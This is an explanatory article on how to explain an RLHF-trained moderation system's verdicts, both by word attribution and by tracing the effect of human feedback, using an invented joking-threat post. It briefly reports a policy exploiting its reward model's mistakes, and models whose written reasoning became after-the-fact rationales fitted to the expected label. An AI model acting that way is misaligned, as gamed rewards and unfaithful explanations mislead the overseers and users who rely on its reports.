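# Explaining how human feedback shaped a model's behaviour

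## The moderation system and the two questions it must answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used RLHF to build their chatbots. A social platform can use the same method to train a system that decides which posts stay up. Someone who asks the platform to explain a decision may want to know what in the post led to it, or how the people who trained the system influenced it.

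Suppose a user posts "I'll murder my brother if he eats my leftovers again". The platform's moderation system flags the post as a threat and hides it. The user appeals, saying it was a joke, and asks why the system flagged it and whether the moderators taught it to treat jokes as threats. This case and the numbers used for it below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the system has only two possible verdicts, "flag" and "allow".

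The appeal runs two questions together, and a platform could answer them like this:

| | Decision explanation | Feedback explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the system flag this post? | How did moderators' feedback affect the flag? |
| Sample answer | The word "murder" weighed most. Without it, the system would have allowed your post. | Before we trained the system on moderators' choices, it would have allowed your post. Moderators mostly preferred to flag joking threats, and that training changed the verdict. |
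| Where to look | The post and the finished model | The feedback, and the model before and after training on it |

A decision explanation describes why a fixed, trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. A feedback explanation describes how the human feedback used in training changed the model's behaviour. The field seems to have no settled names for these, and people often give a decision explanation when asked for a feedback explanation.

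### From moderators' choices to a verdict

The platform begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. That model already carries associations: "murder" turns up in crime reports and threats, and also in a great many jokes about siblings. Engineers then show it example posts with the right verdict attached, a step called supervised fine-tuning, mostly so that it outputs "flag" or "allow" and nothing else. The result is the starting model, the one on which the moderators' feedback will act. (Example verdicts come from people too, and where they do much of the teaching a feedback explanation has to cover them. In the invented case they are few, and none concerns a threat.)

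Next, moderators go through the posts and mark the better of the two verdicts for each one. The post with its two verdicts is a preference pair, the mark is a label, and the moderator is a labeler. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That reason hardly applies here, since a moderator can write "flag" as fast as she can pick it. With only two verdicts, preferring "flag" amounts to labelling the post as a violation.

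Lambert's other point, that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often just better than the alternative, applies more closely to moderation. A moderator who would have left the joke up with a warning has no button for that, so her reluctant "flag" looks the same as a colleague's confident one.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each verdict on a post has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one verdict to the other:

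P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If moderators prefer "flag" nine times out of ten on posts like the joke, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 2.2, because sigmoid(2.2) is about 0.9. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 3 for "flag" is uninformative without the score for "allow" on the same post.

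A reward model learns to produce these scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Engineers train it to make −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) small across all the labels, which means giving high probability to the choices moderators made. They build it to score verdicts on posts that no moderator has read. This makes its scores harder to explain, because the score for "flag" on the leftovers joke may depend on labels that moderators gave to quite different posts.

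The model that produces the verdicts is called the policy. (The platform's written moderation policy is a separate thing; "rules" is the safer word for it.) During reinforcement learning the policy receives a post and generates a verdict, called a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout, and an update makes high-scoring verdicts more likely. Since the reward model only approximates the moderators, a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up exploiting its mistakes. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting model:

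average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Say the starting model flags the joke with probability 0.2, the reward gap in favour of "flag" is 2.2, and β is 0.5. Moving to a probability of 0.9 raises the average reward by 0.7 × 2.2, or 1.54. The KL divergence is about 1.15, so the penalty is about 0.57, which is less than the gain in reward. If the reward model had scored the two verdicts equally, any move would have added a penalty without raising the reward, so considering this post alone, the policy would have stayed at 0.2.

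Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route. It trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any rollouts scored by one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives it from the solution of the penalised objective above. Writing π for the policy's probability of a verdict and π₀ for the starting model's, the loss on one pair is:

−log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

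The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen verdict, relative to the starting model, by a larger factor than that of the rejected verdict. At the first step the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2 on every pair. Training therefore also adjusts the model on pairs where it already gave the verdict the moderator chose. This means a label in the training data can agree with the flag without having changed any verdict.

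### Why neither answer yields the other

Suppose the moderation systems on two platforms, A and B, both flag the leftovers joke. An engineer runs the same tool on each system to highlight the words that contributed most to the decision, and both times it highlights "murder". Both systems allow the post if that word is deleted, so the explanations of the two decisions are identical.

At platform A, the starting model flagged the joke with probability 0.2. Moderators then reviewed several hundred joking threats and mostly preferred "flag", perhaps because their instructions told them not to guess at tone. Training on those labels raised the probability to 0.9. At platform B, the starting model already flagged the joke with probability 0.9 because of associations it had learned in pretraining. Moderators there reviewed spam and slurs and never saw a joking threat. The reward model scored the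 two verdicts on such posts about equally, and training did not change the probability.

The statement "Our moderators' choices led to this flag" is true at Platform A and false at Platform B, and the two platforms need different remedies. Platform A can rewrite its instructions and have moderators relabel the joking threats. Platform B has no bad labels to correct, and its moderators would have to start labelling a kind of post they have never handled. Nobody could tell from the highlighted word which platform they were dealing with.

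B's probability was the same before and after, which matters because the absence of joking threats from the moderators' queue would not be enough to rule out an effect from the labels. Labels on slurs could have made the system stricter about hostile-sounding language in general, including family jokes, and a search of the labels for posts that resemble the flagged one would miss that.

The difference between the two sets of moderators is plausible. *What's in My Human Feedback?* presents a method for describing what people favour in preference datasets. It found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM, two datasets of choices between chatbot answers, disfavour them. Those people were judging answers rather than moderating posts, so the finding shows only that groups of labelers can have opposite preferences about humour.

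Conversely, an auditor who has read every label in a system's feedback history may be unable to work out from the labels alone which words led the system to flag a given post. Suppose one system's moderators preferred "flag" on a few hundred threats, most of which contained both a violent word and a family member as the target. The system now flags two new posts. One is the leftovers joke, and removing "murder" reverses the verdict. The other reads "My brother won't make it to Sunday dinner, I'll see to that". It contains no violent word, and removing "I'll see to that" reverses the verdict. A moderator who marks "flag" does not record which part of the post led her to do so, and the labels were compatible with the model learning either cue, or both.

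### How close real systems come

Documented moderation systems from 2025 and 2026 combine most of the invented system's parts in different ways. The closest deployed system is KuaiMod, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues built for the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou and describe in *VLM as Policy* (2025). Moderators assign videos to violation categories, a larger model writes reasoning that leads to each category, and engineers fine-tune a smaller model on the result. They then sample the smaller model several times on each video, pair an output that agrees with the reference answer with one that doesn't, and train on the pairs with DPO. Software builds these preference pairs from the moderators' labels, so the moderators never choose between two outputs. The preferred output contains another model's prose as well as the human verdict.

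Lu and colleagues tested versions of KuaiMod on 1,000 videos. The original model correctly classified 52.7% as violating or acceptable, the version without DPO 87.4%, and the full system 92.4%. With 874 and 924 correct verdicts, the two trained versions must both have been right on at least 798 of the videos. It would be a mistake to credit the DPO stage for those verdicts. Moderators still deserve much of the credit, because the supervised stage also used their labels and the original model did little better than chance.

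The research system closest in form detects sexist posts, and its evidence points more to pretraining than to feedback. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) used posts that six annotators had each marked as sexist or not. It made the majority's verdict the chosen response and the opposite verdict the rejected one, which is almost exactly the invented set-up, with a vote in place of a single moderator. OpenAI's gpt-4o scored an F1 of 0.724 before this training and 0.821 after standard DPO on 5,536 pairs. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, and is averaged here over the two classes. With two classes, that average cannot exceed accuracy, so the model already gave the reference verdict on at least 72% of test posts before this training. On those posts, a verdict that matches the annotators' label is weak evidence that their feedback produced it.

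Wang and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same data and reached 0.820, statistically tied with DPO. We would expect roughly this result if a preference between two opposite verdicts carries no more information than a label on the post.

Other systems use reinforcement learning without preferences. Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models on three real moderation tasks in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Their reward gave equal weight to a match with the expert label, the format of the output, its length, and a rubric score for the reasoning. They set β to zero because the models did better without the penalty. Expert labels were scarce because reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. An explanation of how feedback shaped one of these models would have to separate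 the effect of the experts' labels from the effect of the rest of the reward.

It could not rely on the model's written reasoning either. Liu and colleagues found that when models were rewarded only for correct labels, their reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and they increasingly produced rationales that fitted the expected label after the fact. Such text is poor evidence about the decision and even weaker evidence about the training.

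According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's internal Safety Reasoner was first trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgements. This kind of model receives the written rules with each post, whereas older classifiers have to infer them from labelled examples. An edit to the rules could therefore change the verdict on the leftovers joke even if the feedback stayed the same, so an honest answer to the appeal would also have to name the rules in force that day.

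*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), also from Meta, describes a less closely related system for advertising. One model summarises an advertisement, another judges the summary, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rewards summaries that lead to the correct judgement. Most labels on the roughly 120,000 training examples come from a larger model, with a small human-annotated set to anchor them, so an attempt to trace a verdict back to human feedback would soon lead to that larger model.

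None of this work is designed to tell a user how feedback affected a verdict. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) comes closest to answering the second question. Its method explains an unsatisfactory response by finding the training examples behind it. It assumes that if the policy generated a response, the reward model must have scored that response highly, so explaining the high score is enough. This works at platform A. At platform B, the reward model barely distinguishes the two verdicts, and the policy flags the joke because the starting model already favoured the flag and training did not change that. A search for the labels behind the high score would still return some labels, so the user would be told that feedback explained a flag it had not changed.

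## Deciding what it means for feedback to have affected a flag

Saying that moderators' feedback affected the flag means comparing the platform's system with one it might have had. Philosophers call this a counterfactual claim. In David Lewis's theory, the best known of its kind according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the truth of such a claim depends on how similar other possible worlds are to ours. For a moderation system, the difficulty is more practical, because the platform might have had many other systems, and some would flag the leftovers joke while others wouldn't.

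Defining what it means for feedback to have affected a flag takes four choices. The unit is the feedback whose effect is in question, which could be one label, one moderator's labels, a team's labels, everything labelled under one version of the guidelines, or all the feedback. The change is what happens to that feedback in the imagined alternative, where it could be deleted, flipped, given a different weight, or replaced with other feedback. The outcome is what is compared, such as the verdict, the probability of "flag", or the gap between the reward model's two scores. The comparison is the model used as the baseline, either the starting model or one that went through different training.

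### Twelve labels on joking threats

Suppose the platform has only twelve labels on joking threats, from three teams of moderators. Team A gave four "flag" labels, team B gave five "flag" labels, and team C gave three "allow" labels. To leave out the complications of training, let the model have a single parameter, the probability that a moderator prefers "flag" on a joking threat. The best-fitting value is the share of "flag" labels, 9/12 or 0.75. The system flags the post if this probability is above 0.5.

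| Change to the labels | "Flag" labels | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 12 | 0.750 | flag |
| Delete one "flag" label | 8 of 11 | 0.727 | flag |
| Delete team A's four | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | flag |
| Delete team B's five | 4 of 7 | 0.571 | flag |
| Delete both teams' labels | 0 of 3 | 0 | allow |
| Flip team A's four | 5 of 12 | 0.417 | allow |

Whether team A's labels changed the verdict depends on what we compare them with. If we delete the labels, the flag stands, which is what would happen on a platform where team A never labelled these posts. If we flip them, the verdict becomes "allow", which is what would happen if team A had labelled the posts and come to the opposite view. Both calculations are right, and a user who asks whether the moderators taught the system to treat jokes as threats could reasonably mean either comparison.

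Flipping a label is a stronger change than deleting it, because flipping takes the label from one side and gives it to the other. Here, removing the flag takes six deletions but only three flips. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found a similar difference in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. They estimated that for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images would make models misclassify the test image, while mislabelling 35 would be enough. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) presents an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of labels whose reversal would change a given prediction, and proposes it as a way to challenge the prediction. A user could fairly complain that a flag depends on three labels, though that alone wouldn't show that any of the three is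 wrong.

A platform considering new guidelines can replace team A's labels with those the team would give the same posts under the new text. If the team then split two and two, the share would be 7/12, about 0.583, and the system would still flag the joke. Reweighting the labels is a milder change. Counting team A's labels at half weight gives 7/10, and gradient methods use smaller changes of weight to estimate a label's effect without retraining.

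The choice of unit can also reverse the answer. Suppose teams A and B worked under guidelines that prohibited guessing at tone, while team C worked under an older version that allowed it. Deleting only team A's labels or only team B's leaves the flag in place, but deleting everything labelled under the newer guidelines removes it. So the newer guidelines affected the flag, but neither team that applied them did.

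*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) contains a voting example with the same structure. One voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and all eleven go to the winner. If each voter has to cast their votes as a block, only the voter with eight is a cause of the win. If voters can split their votes, the voter with three is also a cause, with half the other's degree of responsibility. Treating a team as one unit likewise rules out the possibility of half its members choosing differently.

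Deleting team A's labels did not change the verdict, but it lowered the probability of "flag" by 0.125 and cut the reward gap from about 1.10 to 0.51. The user cares about the verdict, but it is a poor measure of the feedback's effect. Ilyas and colleagues considered recording only whether a classifier was right, which discards the model's confidence, and instead chose the margin between the correct class's score and the next best one. The same reasoning favours measuring the probability of "flag" and then checking whether it crossed 0.5.

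The platform also has to choose a model to compare against. A model trained on no labels would give a probability of 0.5, so the twelve labels together raised it by 0.25. This comparison can't show team A's effect, because the starting model lacks everyone's labels. Isolating one team's effect requires training another model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used DPO to fine-tune a separate model on feedback from each of several demographic groups. Comparing such models shows what changes when one group's feedback replaces another's, but not what a group's feedback adds to a mixture.

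Even "the same system without team A" is ambiguous if other teams' labels depended on team A's. Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied this in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, using simulated robots that several scripted users corrected in turn. For their reference, they reran the whole deployment without one user, so the remaining users reacted to a different robot and gave different corrections. When users took over control completely, retraining on the remaining users' logged corrections in their original order matched this reference to within training noise.

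When users moved the robot only part of the way towards their own choice, none of the methods Pathak and Krishna tested recovered that choice. Each recorded correction included part of the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape. Moderators who see the system's suggested verdict before choosing may be in a similar position. On such a platform, deleting team A's labels would not remove whatever influence they had on team B through the suggestions.

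### When no single label makes the difference

The system still flags the joke if we delete any one of the twelve labels, but not if we delete all nine "flag" labels. The verdict is overdetermined, meaning that more labels support it than are needed.

The usual test for the effect of one training example has this problem. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, defines leave-one-out influence as the change in a model's loss on a test case when training omits that example. Every label here scores zero if we measure the change in the verdict instead of the loss. If we use the probability, each "flag" label scores 0.023. The nine scores add up to about 0.20, but deleting all nine labels lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.

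Deleting one "flag" label has little effect while many others remain. The first deletion causes a drop of 0.023, but the last one, when a single "flag" stands against three "allow" labels, causes a drop of 0.25. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this is common, and that a coherent group of examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. So the platform could truthfully tell each moderator that no single choice of hers made a difference, even though the moderators together produced the flag.

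*Responsibility and Blame* addresses the same problem in elections. In an 11–0 vote, no single voter could have changed the result, so testing whether the result would have been the same without a given vote finds no causes. The paper instead counts how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. Here that number is five, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. In a 5–4 vote, each voter on the winning side gets 1. Among the twelve labels, two other "flag" labels would have to flip before one became decisive, so each of the nine gets 1/3. This is a defensible way to acknowledge a label that changed nothing alone, but it only counts labels and ignores how training used them.

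### Dividing the effect between the teams

Leaving out one team at a time doesn't divide the effect properly either. Deleting team A's labels lowers the probability by 0.125, deleting team B's lowers it by 0.179, and deleting team C's raises it by 0.25. Those contributions add up to about 0.05, but the labels together moved the probability by 0.25.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the whole amount among the teams. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data. We add the teams' labels one team at a time, refit the model after each addition, and credit each team with the change in probability that its labels made. We repeat this for every possible order of teams and average each team's credit. With no labels, the probability starts at 0.5.

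| Order of arrival | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.500 | 0 | −0.250 |
| A, C, B | +0.500 | +0.179 | −0.429 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +0.500 | −0.250 |
| B, C, A | +0.125 | +0.500 | −0.375 |
| C, A, B | +0.571 | +0.179 | −0.500 |
| C, B, A | +0.125 | +0.625 | −0.500 |
| Average | +0.30 | +0.33 | −0.38 |

The averages sum to +0.25. Team A gets no credit when it arrives just after team B, because team B's labels alone have already raised the probability to 1. It gets the most credit when it arrives just after team C, because it then has three "allow" labels to overcome.

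These figures depend on counting every order equally, including those that begin with a platform where only team C has labelled anything, even though no such platform ever existed. They also depend on how likely the starting model, with no labels, was to flag the joke. If that probability were 0.2, the averages would become +0.40, +0.43 and −0.28.

The averaged values also depend on the earlier choices. If the twelve labels arrive one by one and we then add up their values by team, team A gets +0.36, team B +0.45 and team C −0.56. If the outcome is the verdict, A and B each get half the credit and C gets none.

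Team C's negative value means only that its labels pulled towards "allow". In Ghorbani and Zou's applications, the outcome is the model's performance, so a negative value means the data made the model worse. They valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting cancer, and the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative for colon cancer. Someone who read team C's value the same way would conclude that its labels were bad because the team was in the minority.

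The argument behind the Shapley value's reputation as the fair answer is weaker than it looks. Ghorbani and Zou start from three conditions: data that never changes the outcome gets zero, interchangeable sources get equal values, and when separate outcomes are added together, their values are too. They conclude that only the Shapley value meets all three, apart from a scaling constant.

But Hammoudeh and Lowd list leave-one-out among the measures that meet the same conditions. They also list the Banzhaf value, which weights every possible set of other sources equally and produces rankings that are more robust to training noise. Shapley values differ because they must also sum to the total. That is useful for dividing a payment, but it isn't obvious that influence on a verdict divides into portions that must sum to anything.

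The computation this method needs also grows quickly. Three teams make eight combinations, nine sources make 512, and the twelve single labels make 4,096. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) valued nine sources of preference data for a language model, using estimated results for the combinations. The values were broadly consistent across three different reward models used to score the model's responses, and several sources had values close to zero. For a platform, teams or guideline versions are therefore a much more practical unit than labels.

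### Retraining as the standard of truth

In a real moderation system, nobody can work out a label's effect from a share. The most direct evidence comes from counterfactual retraining, in which engineers retrain the model with some of the feedback removed or changed, give the new model the same post, and compare its output with the original model's. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this works for any kind of model, whereas gradient-based estimates rely on strong assumptions, some of which are false for deep networks.

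To test whether team A's labels affected the flag, an engineer would remove them, leave everything else unchanged, and retrain the reward model and then the policy from the same starting model. Stopping at the reward model would only show how the labels affected the reward gap. If the platform added labels in weekly batches, she should also keep the batches in order. Pathak and Krishna found that pooling the remaining corrections and retraining in one pass produced the wrong robot, even when the users' corrections were independent of one another, because what a robot learns last counts for more.

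Removing labels also shrinks the training set, which could change the model whatever the labels were. So she needs a control in which she removes the same number of labels at random. In the twelve-label example, removing four at random leaves the probability at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.625 after removing team A's. However, 126 of the 495 possible sets of four consist entirely of "flag" labels, and removing any of those sets also gives 0.625. Team A's labels therefore mattered only because they were "flag" labels. To test whether it also mattered that they came from team A, she should draw the random sets from other teams' "flag" labels.

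She then has to repeat both removals, and the full training, with several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so training twice on identical data with different seeds gives different models. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports that language models with similar average accuracy at spotting toxic posts classified individual posts differently, and that even the choice of seed can produce such conflicts. If she retrained only once without team A's labels and the flag changed to "allow", the new seed alone might explain the change.

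This noise usually hides the effect of one label. Suppose there are 400 labels on joking threats, 300 of them "flag", and results from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.03, an invented figure. Deleting one "flag" label lowers the share of "flag" labels by about 0.0006. It would take more than 18,000 runs with the label and as many without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to half the effect. Deleting 100 "flag" labels lowers the share by 0.083, and two runs of each kind would be enough. Testing all 400 labels one at a time would take 401 trainings even if training had no noise.

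Giving the paired runs the same seed removes some of the noise, but the comparison still takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured how GPT2-small, a small language model, changed when training left out single sequences from a set of 1,024. It tested 50 sequences with 50 seeds. Each seed needed one model trained with all the sequences and 50 trained with one left out, for a total of 2,550 models.

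Noise can also outweigh the effects of much larger changes to the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on many random subsets of the data. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. By their formula, even perfect predictions of the average effects would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single retrainings, and 0.77 with averages of five.

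The ratios were far lower for two language models, at 0.19 and 0.39. This is encouraging for text moderation, though reinforcement learning adds randomly generated rollouts and could well be noisier. Vary and colleagues also found that estimating the noise from two seeds per subset and correcting for it was as accurate as the usual five-seed procedure, with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Averaging over seeds shows how feedback affects models trained in this way, rather than how it affected the particular model that flagged the user's post. Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly that their method describes a class of models. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the alternative, which keeps the randomness fixed and varies only the training data. An appeal needs the fixed version because it is about the model that made the decision. A platform deciding whether to rewrite its guidelines cares about the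 models it will train next, so the average is better for that decision.

An average can hide an effect, too. In a small regression experiment, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions far more variable from run to run. Removing a label could have the same effect on the joke's flag probability. A probability of 0.6 in every run has the same average as 0.2 in half the runs and 1.0 in the other half, but in the second case whether the user's post stays up depends on chance.

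Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a way to retrain with less compute, which they call downsampling. Researchers train many models on random subsets, each with about 70% of the data, and compare the models that were trained on an example with those that weren't. Every model provides evidence about every example, and 4,000 models were enough for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The method is less suited to measuring the effect of a whole team's labels, because a random 70% subset omits all four of team A's labels less than 1% of the time. It makes more sense to remove a team's labels deliberately.

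A datamodel is a formula fitted to the results of such retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear function that uses the list of training images present to predict the margin. They predicted the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' weights, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the effects measured by retraining. This seems to conflict with the finding that a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' individual effects. A likely reason is that the weights come from models already missing half the data, where the remaining examples were less likely to make up for the loss of one more. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, and few platforms could retrain a moderation policy anywhere near that many times.

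Most platforms would have to choose the labels with a method that takes less computation than retraining, and use retraining only as a check. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared methods for choosing training examples. It planted false facts in a language model's training data, for instance by changing Italy to Canada, then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each fact's subject and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by data attribution methods reduced the false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler baselines.

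Even retraining doesn't guarantee a good ranking of people. Pathak and Krishna had six simulated users with random preferences take over control of a robot, and ranked them by retraining without each one. The ranking had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the users' true influence, and counting each user's relevant corrections did about as well, at 0.24. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the "true" influence, which was measured with a single rerun per user. Retraining did better when one of three users was clearly harmful, identifying that user in 85 to 95% of runs. A platform could probably use retraining to find a team whose labels are very different from the rest, but it shouldn't rely much on the ranking of teams that label similarly.

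## Explaining the flag itself

An engineer needs only the post and the finished model to answer the user's first question. She can score how much each word contributed to the verdict, look for a small edit that would change it, or ask a model to write a reason. Any of these explanations can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Researchers therefore separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what produced the output. Nobody can observe a large model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validation an open problem because conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models.

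### Scores for each word

Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) divide the flag probability between words, much as the Shapley value divided it between teams of moderators. Instead of refitting the model without a team, the software hides some of the words and runs the same model again. Suppose that only three words in the leftovers joke matter, and that the model gives these probabilities:

| Which of the three words are visible | Probability of "flag" |
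|---|---|
| None, or any without "murder" | 0.05 |
| "murder" | 0.80 |
| "murder", "brother" | 0.95 |
| "murder", "leftovers" | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Averaging each word's effect over all six orders in which the words can be added gives +0.79 for "murder", +0.09 for "brother" and −0.03 for "leftovers". These add up to the rise from 0.05 to 0.90. The user would see the post with "murder" in dark red and "brother" in pale red. "Leftovers" would be in faint blue because it makes the threat absurd and so moved the result slightly towards "allow".

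The post's ten words make 1,024 combinations, and each extra word doubles that number, so for longer posts the software estimates the scores from a sample. The scores also depend on how the software hides a word. Deleting "murder" leaves "I'll my brother if he eats my leftovers again", which is unlike most of what the model saw in training. Replacing it with a neutral word could give different scores.

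Integrated gradients use the model's slopes instead. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The engineer picks a baseline input, such as a row of blank tokens, and moves in a straight line from the baseline's numbers b to the post's numbers x. Each number's score is:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the flag probability with respect to number i along the line

A word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers, and the scores of all the words add up to the difference in probability between the post and the baseline. The averaging matters because a confident model responds little to small changes. At a flag probability of 0.9, the probability changes by about 0.09 per unit change in the reward-style score behind it, for small changes, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5. The slope at the post alone would understate how important "murder" was.

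The usual check on either method is to delete words and measure how the output changes. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the change after removing the highest-scoring words, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change after keeping only those words, and should be small. For the joke, hiding "murder" lowers the probability by 0.85, and showing it without the other two words lowers it by only 0.10, so the scores pass. But SHAP also computes its scores by hiding words, so this test rather favours SHAP.

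Other researchers measure plausibility by comparing the scores with words that people have marked as hateful, as in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026). Most moderators would probably mark "murder" too, but a model could have flagged the joke because of "brother". An explanation that correctly highlighted "brother" would then get a low plausibility rating.

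A more demanding test changes the words and compares the effect with the scores. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran one on 16 variants of word scoring for hate speech detection. They replaced words for one race, gender or religion with words for another and measured how much the model's probability changed. The better methods gave those words higher scores when the probability changed more. Hiding one word at a time worked best for BERT, an older language model, while some gradient methods worked best for the newer Qwen3-4B. Taking the overall magnitude of a word's numbers also worked much better than averaging them. A platform should therefore test a scoring method on its own model before showing the results to users.

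### What the scores look like on real comments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a content moderation model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a dataset from about 50 news sites, and tested it on another 4,000. The model classified 94.05% of the test comments correctly, only slightly better than the 92.1% it would have scored by allowing every comment. It caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones, so more than a third of its flags were mistakes.

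SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words. Its explanations looked sensible for real insults, but on wrongly flagged comments it occasionally highlighted a single swear word or political term. One of these comments, probably the study's closest example to the leftovers joke, was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Integrated gradients spread the weight more widely. For one comment that the model correctly allowed, the three highest-scoring words were "away", "war" and "to", from which a user would probably learn little.

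Dhara and Sheth conclude that SHAP is clearer and that integrated gradients capture more context, but their evidence is thin. They judged selected cases by eye, without measuring faithfulness. Their worked examples also show SHAP on flagged comments but integrated gradients on an allowed one, so some of the difference could come from the comments rather than the methods. The study is more useful for showing that word scores can help a moderator spot a bad flag, since a single highlighted word is a good reason to reread the post.

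### The smallest edit that changes the verdict

A minimal edit is the text closest to the original that gets a different verdict. For the joke, it might be "I'll scold my brother if he eats my leftovers again", which the system allows. Anyone with access to the system can check that verdict by submitting the edited post. Showing that no smaller edit would work is much harder, because nobody can try every possible sentence.

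Several small edits may each remove the flag but suggest different reasons for it. Replacing "murder" points to the violent word, while adding "lol" points to the lack of any sign that the user was joking. Some of these explanations are accurate but useless. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output, and a user told that removing a comma would get her post approved would reasonably conclude that the system was broken.

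Software can search for edits by changing words one at a time and rerunning the model. Models have been bad at suggesting the edits themselves. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They used so few possible inputs that they could try them all and find the smallest change that actually altered the prediction.

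When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on the heart disease task its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the data. When the models were asked for the smallest change, their edits tended to be too small. On the income task, the share of edits that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

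Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Asking a model to name the key evidence before editing made the explanations look better, because the edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked as evidence, but it also made them less faithful, because the edits changed the answer less often.

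Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Either way, a moderation platform can let any model suggest edits, run each through the moderation system, and show the user only an edit that works.

### A reason written by the model

A written reason might be "This post threatens to kill a family member." This is the easiest kind of explanation to read but the hardest to check, because a language model generates the reason like any other text, and no step compares it with the computation behind the flag. The invented system outputs only "flag" or "allow", so the platform would have to train it to write reasons too, or get them from another model that did not make the decision.

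Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, offer a partial check of the reasons hate speech detectors give. Their software finds the words that the reason quotes from the post, masks them, and measures how much the probability of a hateful verdict changes. In our example, a reason for flagging the joke that quoted "murder" would score 0.85. A reason that quoted the whole post would score zero, so that a model can't pass easily by quoting everything. Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. On explicit hate, nearly all the models stated a clear verdict, but some, including Mistral 7B, often quoted irrelevant words. The check can't tell a good reason from a bad one if both quote the same word, so "murder is a threat" and "murder is a swear word" would score the same.

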